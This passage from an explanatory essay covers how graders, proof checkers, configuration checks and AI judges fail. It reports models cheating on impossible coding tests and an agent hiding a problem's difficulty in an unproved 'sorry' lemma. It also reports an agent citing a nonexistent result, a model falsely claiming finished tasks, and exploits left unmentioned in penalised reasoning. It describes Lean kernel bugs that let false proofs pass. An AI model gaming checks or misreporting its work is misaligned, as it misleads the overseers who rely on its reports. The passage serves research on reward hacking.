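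Researchers can also measure cheating with impossible coding tasks. No honest program can pass the tests, so any pass must come from an exploit. Anthropic includes such tasks in the system cards it publishes with its models. According to All Things How, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and 12.5% of the time when instructed not to. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives the same default rate for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but with the instruction their rates fell only to 25% and 37.5%, respectively. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports 37.5% by default and 20% with the instruction for Claude Mythos Preview.

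Small differences between these rates may be due to chance. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. With 40 attempts, Opus 4.7 would have cheated only three more times than Mythos Preview by default. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 would mean it cheated 13 fewer times, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Later models are not consistently more honest on such tasks. Roth and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the written instructions. Each model cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of cheating in programming, none cheated more than 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four on ImpossibleBench but used the planted files most often. A model's cheating rate depends heavily on which shortcuts are available and what the instructions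 forbid, so a single rate is not very meaningful.

Researchers make these tasks impossible on purpose, but tests that check too much can make a task impossible by accident. If one of eight attempts at such a task cheats and passes while the other seven fail, the cheating attempt gets +0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125, even if some of those honest programs were correct. The Qwen Team found that problems its model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. When the team removed such problems before training, the model's scores improved on two of three benchmarks and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

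## What do proof checkers and configuration checks leave unchecked?

A test suite runs a program on a few inputs, but a formal proof can cover every input. To specify the function that removes duplicates from a list, a programmer could write three requirements: no item appears twice in the output, every input item appears in the output, and every output item comes from the input. These requirements allow any order, so a function that also sorts the items meets them. The function that compared only neighbouring items fails the first requirement because it leaves 1, 2, 1 unchanged.

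If the programmer forgets the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list still meets the other two. A proof checker will accept a valid proof that it does, even though the function is useless.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A proof in Lean is an expression, and a small program called the kernel checks that its parts fit together. Suppose `h` is a proof that the square of every even number is even, and `p` is a proof that 6 is even. Then `h 6 p` is a proof that 6² is even. The kernel only has to confirm that `p` proves what `h` requires, which is that 6 is even. Long proofs consist of many such steps.

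A proof's style, length and strategy don't affect whether a proof checker's kernel accepts it, so two completely different proofs of a theorem both pass. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models, because a model that writes nonsense gets an error and tries again.

The kernel also prevents a model from leaving gaps in a finished proof. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, but checkers reject any finished proof that still depends on a `sorry`. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in failed attempts, its AI agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one lemma marked `sorry`, even when told not to. In other attempts, the agent labeled a lemma as an established result from the literature, but the result did not exist. A busy reader of an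 ordinary paper might have accepted that citation.

Open problems need a grader this strict because successes are rare. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models up to $300 per problem to settle 68 conjectures from Paul Erdős's collected problems, all open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other models none, so 338 of the 340 attempts failed. If each failed attempt had ended in a plausible written proof and a grader had passed 5% of those, there would have been about 17 false solutions alongside the two real ones.

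Strict checkers reject some correct work. If a model's correct argument relies on standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, the model has to prove those results as well. Adamczewski and Bloom expect their scores to understate mathematical ability for this reason.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom compare their benchmark with First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions. In its second round, thirty expert referees assessed 39 written submissions, and two or three referees read each one. That is at least 78 expert reports for four AI systems on ten problems, and the organisers would need a new set of reports for every new system. The referees could also judge novelty and exposition and ask for minor revisions, which a proof checker can't do.

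AI reviewers are cheaper but miss a lot. In the olympiad study by Pandit and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 56% of the wrong steps. Using several AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several independent AI reviews missed gaps in its arguments. The author then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the paper into Lean, and the gaps emerged within a day or so. The model repaired both the written and the formal proofs.

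The translation took eight days, and Lean accepted the result. But when the author compared it with the paper, he or she found that two branches of the main theorem still depended on assumptions the paper didn't make, so Lean had confirmed a weaker theorem than the paper's.

### Proving the wrong statement

The best-documented cases of this kind come from the Erdős problems. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124 in Lean. The problem starts with some whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all at least 3, that satisfy

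$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r - 1} \ge 1$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of items from a single list of all the powers of these numbers, using each item at most once.

The answer is easy to prove if the list includes zeroth powers, because it then contains a 1 for each starting number. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By a known result called Brown's criterion, such a list can make every positive integer if no item is more than 1 above the sum of the items before it. Take any item $x$ and any starting number $d$. If $d^j$ is the first power of $d$ that is at least $x$, the powers of $d$ before it add up to

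$$1 + d + \dots + d^{j-1} = \frac{d^j - 1}{d - 1} \ge \frac{x - 1}{d - 1}$$

Adding this up over all the starting numbers gives at least $x - 1$, which is what the criterion requires.

The harder version leaves out the 1s, and possibly some higher powers, and requires the starting numbers to have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins 3, 4, 7, 9. No numbers in the list add up to 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the short argument fails. The question is whether these gaps eventually stop.

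In Anh Nguyễn's online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that somebody should first confirm the formal statement. Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Harmonic's AI, Aristotle, had solved the easier version, from two obscure 1997 lists, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the version in the original 1996 paper. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody had noticed the easy solution before.

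The kernel couldn't have caught this, because the formal statement was a fair translation of something Erdős had written. Other statements are mistranslated. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose maintainers have corrected 291 such errors. In 252 cases the formalizer had mistranslated a clear source, in 23 the source relied on an unwritten convention, and in 16 the source itself was wrong.

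Some of the translation errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Another definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean treats the coefficients above the highest power as zero. Since zero is even, no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

Problem 728 had an error at the source. It asks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, with $a$ and $b$ not too small compared with $n$, and with

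$$a + b - n > C \log n$$

Setting $a = b = n$ makes the two products identical, so the first always divides the second. The gap $a + b - n$ is then $n$, which exceeds $C \log n$ once $n is large enough. The corrected statement, in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, also requires the gap to be less than $C' \log n$ for a second constant $C'$. This rules out $a = b = n$ for large $n$, because $n$ grows much faster than its logarithm. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, then proved that infinitely many solutions exist for any two constants. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language.

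One word in a problem's statement can change the answer. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of the first $N$ numbers belonging to it approaches as $N$ grows. If this share never approaches a single value, the set still has an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning. The first part of problem 741 takes a set $A$ for which the sums of two members have positive density, and asks whether $A$ can be split into two parts that each have the same property. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent proved the answer is no for ordinary density and yes for upper density, while the version with lower density is still open.

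### How often misstatements mislead

An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty. Four were impossible to prove as written, so even a strong solver would fail. Only three were weaker than intended, which could lead to a false accept. The sample contained no open problems, and a third of it consisted of simple test statements. The mismatch rate may well be higher for open problems, because nobody has a proof that would expose a mistake.

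Even if few problems are misstated, they can account for most of the apparent successes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 open problems are accidentally easy because they are misstated. If an AI system solves all 30 and 1% of the rest, about three quarters of its accepted proofs will be of the wrong statement. The same problem arises whenever acceptable outputs are rare, but here the false accepts come from errors in the specification. In practice, running automated provers across the *Formal Conjectures* collection and inspecting the results mostly turns up misstated problems.

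People therefore inspect the formal statement after a success. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It solved nine, and experts then confirmed that each of the nine captured the original conjecture. But a faithful statement may cover only part of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count seven problems behind the nine statements and consider four of them unambiguously resolved. For the other three, the agent had settled some parts, a variant, or one reading of an ambiguous word.

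Researchers can also catch errors before attempting a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean, and required their agent to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence before it attempted the conjecture. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses the same conjectures as a benchmark, notes that they carry less risk of such errors than most because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations. A conjecture in geometry may depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning.

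A formal statement is easier to trust if someone other than the solver fixed it in advance. The Lean files for *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below $10^{14}$* (2026) copy the key definition from *Formal Conjectures* byte for byte, so nobody has to trust a new translation. By contrast, *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) reports on an AI system that was given a description of the problem in ordinary language and told to state and prove the conjecture in Lean. Because the system wrote both the formal statement and the proof, a reader has to compare the statement with the original, though this is still much less work than checking the proof by hand.

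### Bugs in the checker

Even if the statement is right, a dishonest solver might attack the checking process, as models do when they alter tests. Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them, and they can redefine a term so that a hard conjecture becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. The model works in one sealed environment, and only its source text moves to another, where Comparator checks it. Comparator confirms that the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to the trusted copy, that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and that the kernel accepts the whole proof when it is rechecked from scratch.

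Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. In July 2026 the kernel turned out to have serious bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) for July 22 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed a malicious program running alongside the kernel to get a false theorem accepted, but Comparator's users were safe.

Another bug, fixed six days later, also got past Comparator. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, on July 25, with no `sorry` in it. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. The developers released a fix within an hour.

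Running a second checker written by different people is an obvious safeguard, but both checkers can accept the same false proof. According to Lean's notes, the independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Lean's developers later fixed another kernel bug, and nanoda had also accepted the false proof that exploited it.

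False proofs can also come from code outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a tiny false proof of the theorem. The security company had found an error in a function for cutting up strings, and the error affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Lean's false-accept rate from these bugs depends on the solver. An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger one, so for most purposes the rate is close to zero. For a solver that has found an exploit, the rate is 100% on every problem until someone fixes the bug. These bugs therefore matter more to a developer who rewards a model for accepted proofs than to a mathematician checking a lemma, because training would reinforce an exploit as soon as one attempt happened to use it.

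A checker written for a single problem is harder to get right than a general kernel. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another benchmark, checks solutions to each problem with a separate program. It withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their programs wouldn't reliably have recognised a correct solution.

### What a proof about software covers

People have long been able to prove that software has certain properties, but the proofs took too much work to be practical. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann predicts that AI will reduce the work enough for such proofs to become mainstream.

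A proof covers only the property and conditions it states. Suppose a model proves that no input up to a certain size can make a library crash with a memory error when the program using it runs in a single thread. This is far stronger than a thousand tests because it covers every input up to that size. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a library that never crashes may still calculate the wrong answer.

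A proof also assumes that the underlying software works correctly. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, an article that bumbledraven (2026) posted on the forum Hacker News, describes two bugs in a program with a Lean proof. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification hadn't ruled out. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. A commenter pointed out that neither was in the part of the program the proof covered.

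### When every configuration check passes

Configurations are files that set up computer systems. They include firewall rules, infrastructure files that list the machines and storage a cloud provider should create, and access policies that determine who may use those resources. As with proofs, software can check many properties of these files without establishing that they do what somebody wanted.

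Suppose a company asks a model to let its outside auditors read the invoices for 2026. The invoices are in the folder `invoices/2026/` of a storage area called `acme-finance`. The model writes this policy for the auditors' accounts, in the format that Amazon's cloud service uses:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-finance/*"
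  }]
}
```

The company runs four checks, and the policy passes them all.

| Check | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The file is well formed | Pass |
| Company policy | Outsiders can't change files, and nothing is open to the public | Pass |
| Deployment | The cloud service accepts the policy and puts it into effect | Pass |
| Trial | An auditor can open a 2026 invoice | Pass |

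But the asterisk stands for everything in `acme-finance`, which also holds payroll records and bank details. If the area contains 50,000 files and 2,000 of them are invoices for 2026, then the auditors have no reason to see 96% of the files they can read. The last line should have ended in `acme-finance/invoices/2026/*`. Without the final slash, `invoices/2026*` would also match a folder called `2026-salaries`.

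Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. A well-formed infrastructure file can fail to deploy because it requests a machine type the provider doesn't offer in the chosen region. Another may deploy and do exactly what the user wanted, but break a company rule that all storage must be encrypted.

The trial in the example could only reveal access that was too narrow. Everyday use tends to reveal the same problem, because auditors will complain if they can't open an invoice but have no reason to try opening the payroll. Excess access can therefore go unnoticed for years. To catch it, the company needs to test that forbidden actions fail, for example by trying to open a payroll file from an auditor's account.

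Network rules can go wrong just as easily. Suppose a database should accept connections from one office, whose computers have the 256 addresses in the range `10.0.5.0/24`. If the model writes `10.0.0.0/8` instead, the rule admits more than 16 million addresses. These are all private addresses, so a policy that only forbids access from the public internet won't catch the mistake, and the office's own connections will still work.

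Some tools translate access policies into logic and work out what they allow for every possible request, much as a proof covers every input. Such a tool would find the problem at once if someone asked it whether the auditors can read anything outside `invoices/2026/`. But someone has to ask that question, which requires knowing which files the auditors were supposed to see.

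## How do graders fail on open-ended writing and advice?

Software can work out exactly which files an access policy lets someone read, but no tool can test medical advice that way. To train models on such tasks, developers often write a rubric for each question and have an AI judge decide which criteria an answer meets.

### How a rubric produces a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual calculation. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The score is

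$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns a criterion's weight if it has a desired feature or lacks an undesired one. The score is the sum of the earned weights divided by the total weight, so it falls between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that can happen when someone pulls a small child by the hand. The judge applies the rubric's three criteria to two answers.

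| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that young children have looser ligaments | 3 | Yes | No |
| Makes a false medical statement | −2 | Yes | No |

Answer A scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8, and answer B scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If A's false statement is that the injury usually needs surgery, the parent would be better off with B. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term "compression" for reducing many qualities to one number. They argue that compression lets easily produced features, such as length and a confident tone, stand in for quality.

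The first two criteria are adapted from a real rubric for this question, which appears in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). One of the rubric's 16 criteria requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice each. None penalises false statements in general.

### When the judge passes too much

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics of this kind. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same criteria to the same answers. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B's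 matched on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

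These figures don't mean that 65% of the model's score was undeserved, because a criterion that has just changed from fail to pass is more likely than most to be a borderline case or a mistake. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed only about 10% of all medical criteria by the panel's standard. But the rise during training is harder to explain this way, and models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine.

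The panel makes mistakes too. GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members each scored around 80 out of 100 for matching medical experts' verdicts, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be errors by the panel.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, provides a separate check. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest on it at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge improved until about step 350 and then stayed level.

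GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each of the 53,447 cases where the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. The descriptions fell into three groups, shown here with invented examples.

| The judge's error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passing an answer that meets part of the criterion | The criterion asks for three symptoms and an explanation of each, but the answer only lists them | 36.0% |
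| Treating something unstated as if the answer had stated it | The criterion asks for advice to see a doctor and the reason, but the answer gives only the advice | 34.6% |
| Accepting a related point in place of the required one | The criterion asks how pregnancy dilutes the blood, but the answer says only that pregnancy affects the blood | 29.4% |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

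For developers who can't afford a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave developers no reason to stop training.

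### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even a perfect judge would reward only what the rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original medical model's answers with those of the version trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

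The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings rose from 4.6 to 5.6 for completeness, but fell from 4.9 to 4.0 for factual correctness and from 5.7 to 2.8 for conciseness.

The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoids" criteria it met fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion and more chances to be wrong, but errors had little effect on the score under these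 rubrics.

The researchers told the judges without the rubric to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Part of the reversal therefore reflects the researchers' view of quality, though most patients would probably share it. The trained model's overall rating also fell much less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

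### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues found a similar divergence in another model family, Qwen3, and tested a remedy. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much, also graded the model's answers to questions outside the training data. In medicine, both judges' scores for the largest model rose at first. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with reward models.

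The remedy, called rubric dropout, removes a random 30–50% of a question's criteria at each step before calculating the reward. All answers are still scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. A stock layout that satisfies "well organised" gets no reward on steps where that criterion is removed, whereas an answer that is better in many ways still does well. On average, though, each criterion keeps the same relative influence, so dropout can help only through the noise it adds. The researchers regard this explanation as an intuition they haven't established.

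Dropping about half of the criteria raised the largest model's average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600. The score rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The biggest gain in medicine was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, but a second run with the same setting scored 23.1%, almost exactly what that model had scored when no criteria were dropped. The gains in science are more convincing because they were between 2 and 7 points at all three model sizes.

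Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, mostly in comparisons of single runs.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model's score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores in medicine and raised those in science by about two points. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have produced a model that scored 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, better than the later averages with dropout. But finding the peak requires a stronger judge or some other warning sign. Dropping 60% of the criteria produced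 slightly worse results than dropping none.

Dropout also cannot supply a missing criterion. If a rubric has no penalty for false statements, no random part of it will have one either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded against rubrics, so its scores might not show the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric.

### What AI judges prefer

A judge without a rubric can consider anything in the answer, but its own preferences influence its judgment. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. Every model placed its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest model, Qwen 3.8 27B.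 These judges had five general criteria, but the average was 1.26 without them. Showing the models' names made the difference slightly smaller.

This may reflect a preference for certain treatments rather than a bias in favour of familiar writing. A model that tends to recommend a treatment will also give higher scores to answers that recommend it, and the recommendation may be correct. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so we can't tell from the study who was right.

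*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using criteria that software can check. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if it was their own. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting all the answers in one style also reduces the bias, which suggests that judges favor their own answers partly because the style is familiar.

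Studies disagree on whether graders favour longer answers. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and found almost no correlation between length and verdict. Neither result separates padding from useful detail, since a longer medical answer, for example, may cover more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer to separating them by testing answers with added filler and answers with parts cut off. Some judges favoured longer answers regardless of content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler but rewarded completeness.

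Developers sometimes check a judge by asking it the same question again, but a judge can be consistent and wrong. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts each time, but when it saw every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, found that judges repeated their yes-or-no verdicts more than 99% of the time while their stated reasons changed. When checking some word limits, they gave different word counts from run to run but still reached the same verdict.

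Scores on a scale are less consistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate single answers ten times each, with some randomness in their sampling. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that answer. The ratings were also generous and often tied, because most answers look good when a judge sees them alone.

### When people disagree

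Stronger models are much better than weaker ones at judging which answer is correct, but not at judging which one people prefer. Norman and colleagues measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better, GPT-4o scored 0.31 and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, they scored 0.45 and 0.46. All 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, while the best reached 0.88 on JudgeBench.

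Many of the disagreements on MT-Bench probably concern answers of similar quality. When the human expert preferred one answer, the better judges chose the same one about 85% of the time. If they had also agreed on 85% of all pairs, with "first", "second" and "tie" equally common, $\kappa$ would have been about 0.78. The 85% figure excludes pairs that the expert called a tie, so those pairs are a likely reason the measured $\kappa$ is lower.

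Other disagreements come from the wording of the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that raters understand words such as "helpful" or "toxic" differently, so an item can have several correct ratings. Averaging the ratings hides this. Suppose half of a group rate some blunt advice about a difficult colleague 9 out of 10 and the other half rate it 3, while everyone rates some bland advice 6. Both average 6. If a small improvement lifts the bland advice to 7, training on the averages will favour it over advice that half of the group thought excellent. A developer also can't tell from a single score which half a particular user belongs to.

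An AI judge can hide the disagreement even earlier, by settling on one reading of a word before anyone sees a score. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) name this problem in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. "Harmful" might refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a rubric can specify which. Specifying how upset a reader must be before a text counts as emotionally harmful is much harder, so a judge that has to answer yes or no must set that threshold itself. One of their examples is OpenAI's rubric for political bias, under which an AI judge has to decide which viewpoints are "legitimate".

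They also discuss an experiment in which a panel of AI judges applied a principle about what benefits humanity and disagreed in 85% of scenarios. They think agreement might be worse, because it would make one contestable reading look like the only one. That is persuasive for questions of value, but on a factual question, such as the safe dose of a drug, agreement between judges that err independently is evidence that they are right.

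One response they describe is to give the judge several rewordings of the same policy and send a case to people when the verdicts differ. Repeating the original wording would produce few differing verdicts if judges are as consistent as Shergadwala's were.

### When tolerance makes small errors harmless

One defence of imperfect judges is that picking the second-best answer does little harm when many answers are good. The medical rankings give this some support. When the judges in the study by Ansari and colleagues ranked answers both with and without the criteria, they preferred the same answer in 91.5% of pairs and chose the same best answer 87% of the time. They put all eight answers in the same order only 16% of the time, but the researchers attribute most of the changes to answers of similar quality.

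The defence can be made exact. Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of an answer $y$ and $s(y)$ its score, and suppose the score is never wrong by more than $e$. If $a$ has the highest score and $b$ is really the best, then

$$q(a) \ge s(a) - e \ge s(b) - e \ge q(b) - 2e$$

If a judge's scores are never off by more than $e$, the answer it scores highest is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. For example, if the best news summary deserves 85 out of 100 and the judge is never off by more than 10 points, the chosen summary deserves at least 65. If anything above 60 is acceptable, that summary is good enough.

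Grading fails when an error in a part of the answer that must be exact barely lowers the score. A medical answer can be well organised, complete and kind, but give ten times the right dose. If a rubric has 30 equal criteria and only one covers the dose, the mistake lowers the score by about three points out of 100. The score is then far more than 10 points too high, even though the judge applied every criterion correctly.

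Tolerance also helps less when the aim is to compare models. Even if two models both give acceptable advice, a grader's 10-point bias towards one can reverse their ranking.

In training, the effect of an error depends on whether the model can influence it. A judge that gives every answer 10 extra points does no harm, because training subtracts the group's average. A judge that gives one extra point per hundred words would barely affect a choice between two drafts of similar length, but it would reward the model for writing more at every step. The errors Yang and colleagues measured were also mostly in one direction. At step 600 of ordinary medical training, the two judges disagreed on 44% of all criteria, with the training judge more generous on 41.5% and stricter on only 2.5%. The gap between their overall scores had grown from 29 points to as much as 44, so a limit on $e$ that held at the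 start of training would not have held at the end.

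## Is reward exploitation more common in exacting tasks, or only easier to see there?

The most detailed counts of reward exploitation come from code, where cheating often leaves evidence, such as a failed hidden test or a log of the model opening a file it shouldn't have. When a model writes a persuasive but poor essay, the only evidence is the essay itself, and recognising its faults takes a better judge than the grader that passed it.

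### What a count of known cases measures

The number of exploits on record depends both on how often models exploit their graders and on how often somebody notices. If $e$ is the share of outputs that are exploits and $d$ is the share of exploits that investigators detect, then, leaving false alarms aside,

$$\text{recorded rate} = e \times d$$

If models exploited the grader in 10% of coding tasks and 30% of essays, and investigators detected 80% of the coding exploits but only 10% of the essay exploits, the recorded rates would be 8% for code and 3% for essays, even though exploitation was three times as common in essays. Estimating the true rate from the recorded one requires knowing the detection rate, which is much harder to measure for essays.

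Impossible coding tasks avoid this problem, because any pass must be an exploit, so $d$ is close to 1. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. An open-ended equivalent might be a request to summarise an article that the user forgot to attach. But that would catch only wholly invented summaries, and most bad summaries are of articles the model has read.

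Investigators who count exploits by reading a model's reasoning may find fewer even as exploitation increases. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solutions with features typical of exploitation became 26% more common during the run, while words associated with exploitation became 61% less common. The share of exploits that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, words associated with exploitation stayed about as common, which suggests that the penalty caused their decline in the first run.

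If exploits increased in line with the features of the solutions, these percentages imply the following numbers for every 100 exploits at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Exploits not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All exploits | 100 | 126 |

A developer who counted only the exploits that the model mentioned would have reported a 10% fall, although the total had risen by about a quarter. Google could detect the exploits that the model didn't mention because they left recognizable features in the solutions. With an essay, investigators may have no such features to compare with what the model mentioned.

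### Training for approval in reading and programming

A fair comparison needs the same measurement on both kinds of task. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came close to making one, using small models that are now well out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model to score well with a reward model. The paper examined whether this makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people.

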